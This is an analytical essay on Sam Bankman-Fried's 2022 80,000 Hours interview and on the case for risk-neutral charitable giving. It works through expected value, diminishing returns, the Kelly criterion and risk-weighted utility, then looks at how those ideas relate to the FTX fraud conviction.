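# Sam Bankman-Fried's 80,000 Hours interview and the case for risk-neutral giving

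## The April 2022 interview and who said what in it

Sam Bankman-Fried is an American former cryptocurrency executive who in early 2022 ranked among the hundred richest Americans and had promised to give away nearly all of his fortune. He made the money with two companies. Alameda Research, started in late 2017, was a trading firm that bought and sold cryptocurrencies for its own profit. FTX, founded in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies with one another. FTX passed customers' money to Alameda and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence in June 2026 (McGreevy, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid to overturn 25 year prison sentence*, 2026).

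Seven months before FTX's bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried appeared on a podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Rob Wiblin, then its head of research, interviewed him in February 2022, according to 80,000 Hours (2022). Wiblin and his producer, Keiran Harris, released the episode on 14 April under the title *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good*. About six minutes in, the two men discuss how much risk people should take with money they mean to give away, in a short passage that has been argued over ever since.

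80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. One of its early ideas was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained in a 2024 podcast episode, *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, that a doctor working in a poor country does a great deal of good, but someone who earns more elsewhere may be able to pay for many such doctors. MacAskill had put the idea to Bankman-Fried over lunch, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT with no career plan. Bankman-Fried asked The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, whether it would rather have him on staff or have his donations, and they told him, "Definitely your donations." He went to Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm,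 and from there into crypto. Hoffower wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* (2022) that by the time FTX fell, he had pledged to give away most of a $26 billion fortune.

80,000 Hours had a stake in Bankman-Fried's story. In its statement *Regarding the collapse of FTX*, it acknowledged that it had encouraged him to earn to give and held him up as a positive example. Wiblin, the host, had also known him for years. The interview is friendly, and Wiblin often supplies an argument that Bankman-Fried then agrees with, so attributing the arguments takes some care.

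### Expected value, risk neutrality and diminishing returns

Suppose a donor can either give a vaccination clinic $1,000 for certain or toss a coin to give it $3,000 or nothing. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so the toss has an expected value of half of $3,000, or $1,500. A donor who is risk-neutral in dollars compares only expected values and takes the toss.

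But suppose the clinic reaches 100 children with its first $1,000, 50 with the next and 30 with the one after, because the remaining families live further and further away. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning each further dollar does less good than the one before. Winning the toss would now vaccinate 180 children, so the toss averages 90, against 100 for the sure money. A donor who is risk-neutral in value, meaning she ranks bets by the average good they do, keeps the $1,000. She refuses the toss only because the extra money buys less, not because she is cautious by temperament.

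### The exchange

Wiblin opens by asking what led Bankman-Fried to do anything as risky as starting a crypto trading firm and then an exchange. Bankman-Fried begins to answer but breaks off, and Wiblin suggests, "Expected value?"

In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, Bankman-Fried then argues that good has no diminishing returns. He says that "more good is more good", and that having done some does not make the next piece matter less. He is less sure about money. He asks whether a donor could give so much that further money stops mattering, and replies that he does not exactly know. For scale, he cites the world's eight billion people, government budgets in the tens of trillions of dollars a year, and a cost of perhaps $1 billion a year to mitigate the effects of a single tropical disease. From this he guesses that the world could absorb billions a year, and so at least $100 billion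 in all before a donor risks running out of good things to fund. He concludes that a person in that position should be aggressive and try to hit home runs.

The claim about good is close to a truism, so the argument depends on the claim about money, which is weaker than it sounds. A donor can know roughly where good uses for money run out without knowing how quickly they get worse before that point. The coin toss was a bad bet even though the clinic could have spent all $3,000 on vaccinating children.

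It was Wiblin who turned this into a rule about gambling. People learn their instincts about risk from daily life, he said, where losing everything is terrible and becoming a millionaire only improves things so much. With doing good, "you don't hit declining returns like that at all", though he immediately limited this claim to fortunes that one individual could build up. He concluded that "you kind of want to just be risk neutral". He then described someone with $10 billion staking all of it on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. For a person spending the money on himself that would be madness, Wiblin said, but from an altruistic point of view it is "not so crazy", and "maybe that's an even bet". It is an even bet for a donor who is risk-neutral in dollars, because half of $20 billion is $10 billion, which gives him no reason to take or refuse it. Any diminishing returns would make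 refusing the better choice.

"Completely agree," Bankman-Fried answered. That reply alone is weak evidence of his views, because he says the same thing elsewhere in the interview about obscure election officials, overcautious donors and career plans with a one-in-five chance of doing harm. He gave better evidence when he went on to say that a strategy for making at least a million dollars looks very different from one that optimises for "just the linear amount that you make". Optimising for that amount is risk neutrality in dollars, or very near it. He gave FTX as an example. Alameda was already doing well, and he saw "no reason to stop at just doing well".

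Bankman-Fried was even more direct more than two hours later, when Wiblin recalled that in the early days Bankman-Fried had often accepted some risk of going bust for a chance to make many times more money. Bankman-Fried agreed that he had chosen whatever had the highest expected value, rather than securing a moderately good path and treating anything more as a bonus. He called the choices scary, and said that if the team had not handled things exactly right there would have been "a significant chance of going bust". Towards the end, he told Wiblin that the best strategy for maximising impact is "one that probably fails". He thought effective altruists should almost celebrate people who try such strategies and fail.

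He also applied the idea to grants. He gave the example of a grant that looks good after 48 seconds of thought, when twelve more hours of study would leave the decision unchanged in 98% of cases. He would make the grant without the extra study and accept that some of the results would look embarrassing.

### The $15 billion bet

The example that critics have quoted most comes from the text that 80,000 Hours posted with the episode, not from the conversation. It offers a choice between donating $1 billion for certain and taking a 10% chance of donating $15 billion. 80,000 Hours advises the reader to go with the highest expected value "and so swing for the fences". The gamble's expected value is $1.5 billion, 50% more than the certain donation, but it has a 90% chance of giving nothing. 80,000 Hours describes this as a "totally rational but rarely seen high-risk approach to philanthropy" and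 names Bankman-Fried as its champion.

Wiblin wrote the episode description. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, published in November 2022, he said that he had been trying to summarise his guest's views very quickly and had made them sound like his own. He also took back the phrase "totally rational". In reply to a reader's question under the post, he added that colleagues rarely checked the substance of such posts and that podcast feeds limit a description to 4,000 characters.

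The hastily written description defines expected value as probability multiplied by the *goodness* of the outcome, but then compares two sums of money as if dollars and goodness were the same thing. The clinic's donor would make the same mistake if she took the coin toss. Wiblin later said that by "totally rational" he had meant thinking in terms of expected value in general, not maximising dollars, but readers in April 2022 had no way of knowing that.

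The $15 billion bet and the words "totally rational" come from 80,000 Hours' summary, not from Bankman-Fried, though it is easy to attribute them to him. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, a careful post published on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the collapse, correctly labels the description as 80,000 Hours' summary but quotes it under a heading about Bankman-Fried's own articulation of his views. The line "altruists should be risk-neutral gamblers" is also a paraphrase. It combines two of Wiblin's phrases, "risk neutral" and "radical gambles", and Bankman-Fried's only contribution was to agree.

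Judging by what he said elsewhere, Bankman-Fried still held most of this view. But it matters which bet a critic attributes to him. In the interview, he agreed that an altruist should be open to a gamble with no average gain in dollars, but nobody asked him about one that fails nine times in ten.

### How he reasoned about founding FTX

Bankman-Fried liked to put numbers on things that are hard to measure. In January 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, that being quantitative is hugely powerful even when you know you are forgetting an enormous number of factors.

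The calculation that took Bankman-Fried into crypto, which he described to Wiblin, is a typical example of his reasoning. In late 2017, a few billion dollars' worth of Bitcoin changed hands each day, at prices that differed by a few percent between exchanges. A firm that bought on the lower-priced exchanges and sold on the higher-priced ones might handle 5% of the volume, or about $100 million a day. At a 1% profit, it would make $1 million a day, which he thought could double the money available to effective altruism at the time. The data looked like it might be fake, but he could find out in about a month, so he tried.

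Wiblin asked whether Bankman-Fried had formally multiplied FTX's odds of success by the payoff and compared the result with staying put. "That is effectively the math that we went through," Bankman-Fried said. He had put the chance of building a better platform than the existing ones at 80% or more. But he had no idea how to attract customers, so he gave the company only a 20% chance of being at all successful, which made him the most optimistic person there.

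He weighed that against the income of the existing platforms, a few billion dollars a year. He divided by five and got about $400 million a year, which implies roughly $2 billion for the biggest exchange. That figure assumes that FTX would become the biggest exchange if it succeeded, which he said one probably shouldn't assume. He lowered the estimate to perhaps $100 million a year, or something like a billion dollars of value. The lower annual figure equals a 20% chance of an exchange that earns $500 million a year. He thought FTX would probably fail but still looked "quite good" in expectation.

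This is fairly ordinary reasoning about a start-up. Most new companies fail and investors back them anyway, and FTX's expected value of a billion dollars was far below the $100 billion at which Bankman-Fried feared that good uses for the money might run out. It also differs from Wiblin's coin toss, because Bankman-Fried was not describing a bet of everything he had on one throw. The weakness of the calculation is that it values the 80% chance of failure at zero, as though the worst an exchange could do is earn nothing, and leaves out what customers might lose. Wiblin did not ask about those losses, and later wrote that he regretted the omission.

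The FTX story became his standard illustration. In another interview, which aired in May 2022, the host used it to explain expected value to listeners. Bankman-Fried called the method "the default correct way in some senses" to calculate something. The show replayed the interview after FTX collapsed, under the title *Sam Bankman-Fried Revisited*.

### His qualifications

Bankman-Fried also made more cautious remarks in the 80,000 Hours interview, which the quotations leave out. When Wiblin asked him for the best case against spending quickly, he answered that donors may find better uses for money as they learn more, so they should hold enough in reserve. He said a plan to spend 80% of the money within five years would be "potentially a big problem", though he would not call it provably wrong. Spending 10% in that time worried him much less.

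He also doubted how much money the world could use in a single year. He could imagine spending a few billion dollars a year well, and possibly a lot more. He would not be completely shocked if someone could spend $10 billion a year really usefully, but it might surprise him a little. AI safety was one of the unknowns, since he thought it might need either a gigantic sum or very little. He was conceding, though vaguely, that giving has diminishing returns. This also matters for his $100 billion, which would last more than thirty years at two or three billion a year.

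Bankman-Fried, who had given away roughly $50 million to $100 million so far, also forecast his own giving. He thought it about as likely as not that he would end up giving more than $50 billion. He put the chance of giving less than $1 billion below 10%, though he would not say it was as low as 1%. "Something real bad would have to happen," he said. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the coin toss he had endorsed a few minutes earlier, because a single even-money bet of his whole fortune would have put his chance of giving almost nothing at about one half. Either he did not expect to act on Wiblin's example, or he had not compared the two answers.

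### The Stanford talk

He made a starker version of the argument in a talk to Stanford's effective altruism group, transcribed at length in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*. He began from the fact that incomes are very unequal at the top, so a few people who earn to give will supply most of the money. He concluded that students who choose that path should look for whatever makes the most money in expectation. If the odds of hitting the target are above 30%, he said, "you're almost certainly not being ambitious enough". FTX, with odds of 20%, had been about right by that standard.

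He went on to say that the median amount such a student donates will very likely be "zero or very close to it". The median is the middle result, and it can be zero while the average is large. If ten students each have a one-in-ten chance of making $50 million for charity, and one of them succeeds, the median donation is zero and the average is $5 million. He hedged a little, saying that the arithmetic comes out this way more often than not and that a plan should at least look as if it could plausibly work.

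Bankman-Fried said "This stuff is linear," but it is not quite clear what he meant by "this stuff." He had started with the path that makes the most money, and by then he was talking about everyone's total impact on the world, without saying that he had changed the subject. Wiblin went from dollars to good in the same way in the episode description.

The step did little harm for his audience, because a student's donations would hardly change what the next dollar donated could buy, even if the student got lucky. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had estimated in 2021 that donors had committed about $46 billion to giving of this kind, and a listener whose question Wiblin read out during the interview guessed that Bankman-Fried might hold a third of all such money. Donations on that scale would clearly change what the next dollar could buy.

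## November 2022: does the case for risk-neutral giving hold?

Before FTX failed, Bankman-Fried told Matthew Yglesias, an American political journalist, over mocktails that someone with that much money should be indifferent between keeping it and taking a coin toss to double it or lose it all. Yglesias partly took this for casual talk, and thought he had an off-the-record scoop until he found that Bankman-Fried had been saying it in public. The conversation is better evidence of what Bankman-Fried believed than "Completely agree", because this time he described the bet himself.

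After the bankruptcy, Yglesias criticised risk-neutral giving in *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring, but he accepted its logic for modest sums. Suppose a hundred effective altruists could each give $1 million to global health for certain or take a 10% chance of giving $15 million. Yglesias would want all of them to gamble, because about ten would win and the charities would get around $150 million instead of $100 million. The need is so large that each extra dollar would do about as much good as the others.

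Yglesias thought the logic of risk-neutral giving failed for billions of dollars spent on grantmaking, movement-building and politics, where the best opportunities run out. He imagined a "Probability Fairy" offering Bankman-Fried a 50.00001% chance of doubling his whole fortune, with no fraud involved. If Bankman-Fried lost, everything he funded would have to shut down at once, and Yglesias thought that harm would far outweigh the benefit of doubling the money.

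### Wiblin's clarification

Yglesias was also dismayed that others had repeated the idea as sound effective altruist doctrine, and he quoted Wiblin's episode description. Wiblin answered on 25 November 2022 with *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. He entirely agreed with Yglesias about diminishing returns and wrote that being risk-neutral in dollars would be "severely misguided". Returns fall faster when a donor gives billions, and when the field is small, as with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A foundation with $15 billion would fund its best ideas first, and Wiblin guessed that its last grant would do less than half as much good per dollar as its first. He thought one could make a theoretical case for either side of the $15 billion bet, but he leaned towards the sure $1 billion.

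A reader calling themselves "pseudonym" asked the same day whether Wiblin had already held these views in April. If so, the reader said, he had published something he considered severely misguided in order to keep things simple, and the reader wondered what else 80,000 Hours had simplified in this way. Wiblin replied four days later that he had held the views for as long as he could recall. He had been trying to explain expected value to newcomers, more than 99.9% of whom would never deal with billions, and he assumed that the few who did would have advisers. He added that the $10 billion coin toss had sounded wrong to him as soon as he said it. He said he should have compared the even chance of $20 billion with a sure $5 billion or so, but couldn't think of the number in time.

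This is a reasonable account of how Wiblin thought about his listeners. It is less convincing about his guest, who had more than $10 billion, and about the written description, which also gave figures in billions. The reader also pointed out that Wiblin had excused the rough description partly because the interview should supply the subtlety, but on this point the interview hadn't. Wiblin conceded that he had "screwed up a bunch about this episode".

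80,000 Hours added a notice dated 17 November to the transcript, about having promoted Bankman-Fried: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." Wiblin recorded a new introduction on 1 December, and 80,000 Hours replaced the old description in the podcast feed with one that links to his clarification.

### The $15 billion bet with diminishing returns

Wiblin considered including some mathematics on logarithmic returns but left it out, partly because readers might give a very simple model too much weight. The model still helps show where the two sides disagree. It assumes that each doubling of a field's funding adds the same amount of good, so the good done rises with the natural logarithm of the total. If the field's other funding is F billion dollars, a sure $1 billion adds ln(1 + 1/F), and the gamble adds 0.1 × ln(1 + 15/F) on average.

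| Other funding, F ($ billion) | $15 billion multiplies the field by | Sure $1 billion adds | Gamble adds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 5 | 0.236 | 0.161 |
| 11.5 | 2.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| 60 | 1.25 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 1.015 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |

Wiblin estimated that $15 billion would multiply funding for the fields Bankman-Fried cared about most by two to five. That puts F, their existing funding, between $3.75 billion and $15 billion, a range that includes the break-even point. The sure sum is the better choice over most of that range, so Wiblin's preference for it was sensible, but someone with a slightly larger estimate of F could take the gamble without making a logical error.

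Misha Yagudin, who commented on the post the next day, would probably have taken the gamble in the table. Yagudin complained that Wiblin had discussed diminishing returns without looking at a returns curve and had barely mentioned how much money effective altruism had. Yagudin put that at about $60 billion in April and $20 billion after the crash. Either estimate would support taking the gamble, but both cover all the movement's causes, including global health, and Wiblin was counting only the niche ones.

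Yagudin also estimated that refusing the gamble implies the value of a further dollar falls at least threefold, very roughly, once the field has another $15 billion. The gamble has 1.5 times the expected dollars, so it is the worse choice only if its average dollar does less than two-thirds as much good as a dollar of the sure billion. If the value of a dollar falls linearly, the last dollar must then be worth less than a third of the first. On the logarithmic curve, which falls fastest at the start, a drop of about 2.3 times is enough. Wiblin's guess of "less than half" is therefore too close to these thresholds to settle the question alone.

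Yagudin doubted that returns fell so fast. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, had not drastically changed its standard for global health grants even though its funds had changed substantially. The argument was harder to make for longtermism, where he called many existing grants "meh". Still, a richer movement might buy a large stake in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, or AI companies such as Anthropic might want tens of billions. Wiblin replied that a controlling stake in TSMC would tie up more than $200 billion, on the order of a hundred times all spending so far on targeted AI alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He agreed that the matter was unsettled.

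Bankman-Fried had used the same logarithmic formula in a Twitter thread on 10 December 2020, the relevant part of which is reproduced in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, by the investment managers Victor Haghani and James White (2022). Bankman-Fried put the backdrop at a trillion dollars, reasoning that the world's big problems cost trillions to fix. Against that backdrop, even a few billion dollars is a tiny step along the curve, and over so short a distance the curve is almost straight. In the last row of the table, the gamble is therefore almost 50% better than the sure sum.

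So he and his critics could agree on the formula and still disagree about F. A trillion dollars might be right for a donor adding to all government spending on health and poverty, but it is far too high for someone funding AI safety or pandemic lobbying, where Wiblin estimated that a $15 billion foundation would supply most of the money. Bankman-Fried's grants fit a smaller F. As Sarah Constantin pointed out in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, the FTX Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaker that he and his colleagues financed in 2022, backed many small new organisations. It had found no project that could use unlimited money by expanding the same work.

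Under the model, a donor who holds a third of all the money in a field breaks even on a double-or-nothing bet only if his chance of winning is ln(1.5)/ln(2), or about 58.5%. Winning raises the field's total from three units to four, and losing cuts it to two. The Probability Fairy's 50.00001% is far below that threshold. In Wiblin's corrected example, an even chance of $20 billion beats a sure $5 billion whenever the field has more than $2.5 billion from other donors.

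### Small donors and shared risks

A small donor can be nearly risk-neutral in dollars even in a small field. If other donors give $3.75 billion, a 10% chance of $15 million is worth 1.497 times as much as a sure $1 million, close to the 1.5 ratio of their expected dollar values. Wiblin said he would take that gamble, because $15 million from him, spread over several years, would increase the funding of his preferred fields by less than 1%.

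But this only works if donors' bets are independent. If a thousand people with $1 million each take the gamble separately, about a hundred of them win and the field gets close to $1.5 billion. That adds 0.336 on the table's scale, compared with 0.236 if they all play safe. If every bet depends on the same event, such as the price of one cryptocurrency, they have jointly taken the $15 billion gamble, which adds only 0.161, even though each of them is a small donor.

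Effective altruists had known about this problem for years. Tomasik (2013), who credited the point to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gave the example of a charity that relieves one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. If the charity's budget is $110 million, another dollar relieves 0.9 units. If a market crash cuts the budget to $90 million, another dollar relieves a full unit, so a donor who still has money after a crash can do more good with each dollar. Donations do tend to fall with the market. Tomasik cited figures showing that gifts to Yale fell by 28% in 2008–2009, while the market fell by 38%. But he doubted that the effect was huge and still thought altruists should be much more risk-neutral than most investors.

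He was more concerned about diminishing returns at very large sums, because good charities are hard to find and a billionaire has to delegate the search. He guessed that $1 billion would be worth at most about 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million.

The logarithmic model leaves out another harm that both Yglesias and Wiblin stressed. In the model, losing a billion dollars just undoes the gain of a billion, but organisations hire staff and people choose careers because they expect the money to keep coming. If it disappears, their work is left half-finished, and that risk may keep good people from joining such projects. This objection is strongest against a donor who bets money that others already rely on. It would have had little force against Bankman-Fried in 2017, when few people relied on his money.

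The examples also assume that the worst outcome is zero, as Bankman-Fried's estimate for FTX did. One commenter on *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* observed that bankruptcy limits only the gambler's loss and shifts the rest to his creditors. Anyone counting the good and harm done to everybody has to include the creditors' losses.

### Cowen's game and the Kelly criterion

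A donor could accept all of these objections and, like the clinic's donor, still be risk-neutral about how much good she does. Whether she should be is a separate question, and she can't settle it with more money or better data.

In January 2022, on Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a Benthamite, who follows Jeremy Bentham in thinking the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried said. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

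Bankman-Fried cautioned that the second Earth would have to be somewhere humans would never have settled anyway, or it might not double the value, and he wondered how anyone could know the offer was real. But he went along with what he called "the pure hypothetical". Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin-flipping lottery that hardly anyone would pay much to enter, even though its average payout is infinite. Bankman-Fried replied, "Not necessarily," saying he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

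Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 1.02, because 51% of two is 1.02. After ten rounds the average is 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 0.12%. In that one case in 840 there are 1,024 Earths, so the outcome he pointed to was possible but very unlikely. For someone who cares only about the average, one more round always looks better than stopping, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. Maximizing the average therefore justifies every single round but gives no acceptable plan for the whole game.

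A gambler with the same odds and an ordinary bankroll can choose how much to stake. Under the Kelly criterion, she stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximises its average logarithm. In an even-money bet, that fraction is her chance of winning minus her chance of losing. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online explainer, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, on which she should bet 20% of her money. At Cowen's odds she should bet 2%.

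Constantin traces the logarithm to the way bets compound. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by some factor, so her wealth after many bets is her starting money times all those factors. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and over many independent bets the average term in that sum settles near its expected value. Betting the fraction of her money that maximizes the expected logarithm will almost certainly leave her richest in the long run, even if she values every dollar equally.

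Suppose a gambler makes 1,000 even-money bets, each with a 51% chance of winning. If she stakes 2% of her money each time, which is the Kelly fraction, she will typically finish with 1.22 times her starting money. If she stakes 10%, she will typically finish with about 5% of her starting money. Yet staking 10% gives a higher average, 7.4 times the starting money compared with 1.5, because of a few extremely lucky runs.

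In his 2020 thread, Bankman-Fried had recommended betting five times the Kelly amount, though on a different bet. He imagined having $100,000 and one chance to bet some of it, with a 10% probability of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly amount is about $10,000, but he said he would bet more like $50,000 because his utility was "closer to linear". Constantin objects that he treated Kelly as a rule for people who value money logarithmically, when it also follows from the mathematics of repeated betting. That is a fair criticism of the thread, although he had specified a one-off bet. His $50,000 is also odd because someone with exactly linear utility would bet the whole $100,000.

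Haghani and White argue that a person with Bankman-Fried's stated preferences will almost surely go bust, and quickly if he understands financial markets. They consider an investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 99% chance of paying nothing. They think most affluent people would invest between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth, and 1% is about what the Kelly criterion gives. Someone who invested 20% of his wealth twenty times would have an 82% chance of losing 99% of it.

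None of this refutes someone who cares only about the average. Constantin acknowledges that betting everything every time maximises it, and says the choice depends on whether you want vanishingly unlikely outcomes to dominate your decisions. Bankman-Fried had in effect told Cowen that he did. Kelly betting can't be applied to Cowen's game either, because it would mean staking 2% of the Earth, which nobody can do.

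### An alternative to risk neutrality in value

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a principled way to refuse Cowen's gamble. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she argues that a rational choice depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person's function might square them, so that a 51% chance counts as 26%. The first round is then worth 0.26 × 2, or 0.52 Earths, less than the one Earth she already has. She would play only if the chance of success were at least about 71%.

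In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), Buchak shows that such caution can be a good reason to split donations between charities, especially if they succeed under different conditions. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has since used her theory in a model that compares causes, including the welfare of hens and shrimp and the future of humanity. But Buchak also allows people to be neutral about risk, or even to seek it. Under her theory, a reasonable person can turn Cowen down, but it doesn't follow that Bankman-Fried was irrational to accept.

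Another worry about extreme caution is that it might favour human extinction as a way to rule out a terrible future. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) rejects that conclusion because working to reduce future risks might be better. It also raises a difficulty with respecting future people's attitudes to risk, since what we do now affects both who those people will be and how they feel about risk.

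James Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies to Buchak's earlier work more directly. He argues that people may be cautious when choosing for themselves but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. To see the appeal of this view, suppose a donor can either rescue 30 out of 60 people, chosen at random, or take a 51% chance of rescuing all 60. The gamble raises each person's chance of rescue from 50% to 51%, but a donor who squares the probabilities would still refuse it.

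In Cowen's game, by contrast, the people already alive face a 49% chance of death and gain nothing if the gamble succeeds, because the benefit goes to the inhabitants of a second Earth who would not otherwise exist. Someone could therefore agree with Snowden about the 60 people and still refuse to play, for reasons unrelated to risk aversion.

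## 2023 to 2026: did this view of risk lead to the fraud?

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. According to the Second Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that reviewed the trial, prosecutors argued that he had promised customers their money would be safe and used only for cryptocurrency transactions on FTX. Instead, he moved it to Alameda and elsewhere and spent it on things customers had never authorised. The appeal judges wrote that these included real estate, political contributions and investments, and that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", as Neumeister (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

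This bet differed from the one in the interview, where Wiblin's imaginary billionaire staked his own $10 billion. FTX's customers had not agreed to gamble and had no claim on the winnings.

### Betting other people's money

Suppose a trader has $1 billion of his own and secretly takes $8 billion from his customers. He puts all $9 billion into a venture with a 40% chance of doubling the money and a 60% chance of losing it. If the venture succeeds, he returns the $8 billion and keeps the rest.

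| $ billion | Before | Success (40%) | Failure (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Customers | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Together | 9 | 18 | 0 | 7.2 |

On average, the trader quadruples his own money, while the combined money of him and his customers falls by a fifth. He would accept any chance of success above 10% if he looked only at his own balance, but would need more than 50% if he counted everybody's dollars equally. The thresholds differ because bankruptcy caps his own loss at $1 billion, which tempts any trader in this position to gamble, whatever he thinks about charity.

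An altruistic trader might reply that his dollars should count for more than his customers' because his will go to charity. On average he gains $3 billion and they lose $4.8 billion, so the bet does more good than harm if his dollars do more than 1.6 times as much good as theirs. Many effective altruists think the best charities beat ordinary spending in rich countries by far more than that. But the same argument would justify stealing the deposits and donating them, with no gamble at all. The mistake is being willing to take the customers' money, and a donor can be entirely risk-neutral without that willingness.

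Utilitarians have long argued that even someone who cares only about consequences should keep strong moral rules, because people are bad at calculating when to make exceptions. MacAskill made this argument in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal* (2024), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. More than a million people could not get their money out of FTX, and for some it was most of their life savings.

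Bankman-Fried knew the argument that, among humans, the ends don't justify the means. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made it in an essay, which somebody shared on Facebook before Bankman-Fried founded FTX. MacAskill recalled that Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious and asked why anyone would share it.

### What the court heard about risk

Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and dated Bankman-Fried, testified for the prosecution in October 2023 after pleading guilty. She told the jury he had said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. This is close to the game he had told Cowen he would play. Her testimony suggests that he talked this way to colleagues too, and wasn't just humouring an interviewer.

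Ellison's testimony about moral rules is more relevant to the theft. She said Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and told her that utilitarian justifications for rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever maximised utility. She said that over time she became more comfortable with things she would once have found unthinkable, such as sending lenders false balance sheets and taking customers' money.

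Ellison's account is hard to reconcile with the Facebook comment. Bankman-Fried may have changed his mind as he grew richer, or he may never have thought the rule applied to him. Ellison was awaiting sentencing and had a reason to put some of the blame on him, but her account fits his conduct better than the comment does.

Kaplan returned to the coin flip when he sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, treating the willingness to gamble as part of his character and a reason to fear that he would do something very bad again. Kaplan also said Bankman-Fried knew his conduct was criminal and regretted making a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught. This is the closest any court came to linking the philosophy to the crime. But Kaplan was deciding how dangerous Bankman-Fried was, and the jury had only to decide whether he had deceived people on purpose, so neither had to work out where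 his attitude to risk came from.

The Second Circuit rejected Bankman-Fried's appeal, finding that he had "knowingly and intentionally committed large-scale fraud", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether an $11 billion forfeiture order is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

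### Did effective altruist ideas push him?

Within days of the collapse, Vipul Naik argued in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* that Bankman-Fried took extreme risks in a crude approximation of maximising expected value as he saw it, and that at least part of his motivation came from effective altruist ideas, including specific points made by the movement's leaders. Naik thought Bankman-Fried's personality probably explained a lot of his decisions, but that nobody could dismiss the role of these ideas as a catalyst. He believed that effective altruism encourages dishonesty less than other movements do.

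Evidence from the trial supports the claim about risk. The claim about motivation rests mostly on public statements: the Stanford speech, the 80,000 Hours interview, and an 80,000 Hours article called *Be more ambitious*, which used Bankman-Fried as a case study. Naik pointed out that the article told readers to limit their downsides but discussed backup plans only for their own finances, health and career. It had no advice on protecting customers, employees or investors, or charities that might come to depend on the reader's donations. Bankman-Fried's estimate of FTX's value also left out possible harm to these groups.

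All this is good evidence that people he respected encouraged him to take risks, but weaker evidence that they gave him the idea. MacAskill told Greenberg that when they first met in 2012, Bankman-Fried said he had grown up in a consequentialist household, where people judged acts by their results. He was already active on a forum about utilitarian ethics. Effective altruism gave him a career plan and an admiring audience, but he had the moral theory before he met MacAskill.

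Naik also separated the risk-taking from the fraud. He suspected that Alameda was already close to collapse when FTX lent it customers' money, and thought that without the loan both firms might still have failed, but with much less harm to depositors. On this view, a taste for risk can explain how Alameda ended up with a shortfall, but not why Bankman-Fried covered it with customers' money and lied about it.

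Dylan Matthews, writing in Vox after the collapse, blamed an immature culture in effective altruism and wanted the movement to become more risk-averse. That culture could plausibly explain why so many people in the movement trusted a young billionaire, but it explains their behaviour better than Bankman-Fried's. Professional investors with no ties to effective altruism also trusted him.

### Hubris, carelessness and personality

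MacAskill put much more weight on arrogance. He thought success had corrupted Bankman-Fried, who "kept taking these gambles and kept being really successful" until nobody could persuade him of anything. In the early dispute that split Alameda, colleagues had told Bankman-Fried the firm would collapse under his leadership. They called him reckless and said he wanted to double down when he could have accepted a lower return. Then the firm made billions, and some of those critics decided they had misjudged him. MacAskill now thinks Alameda should have failed at that point.

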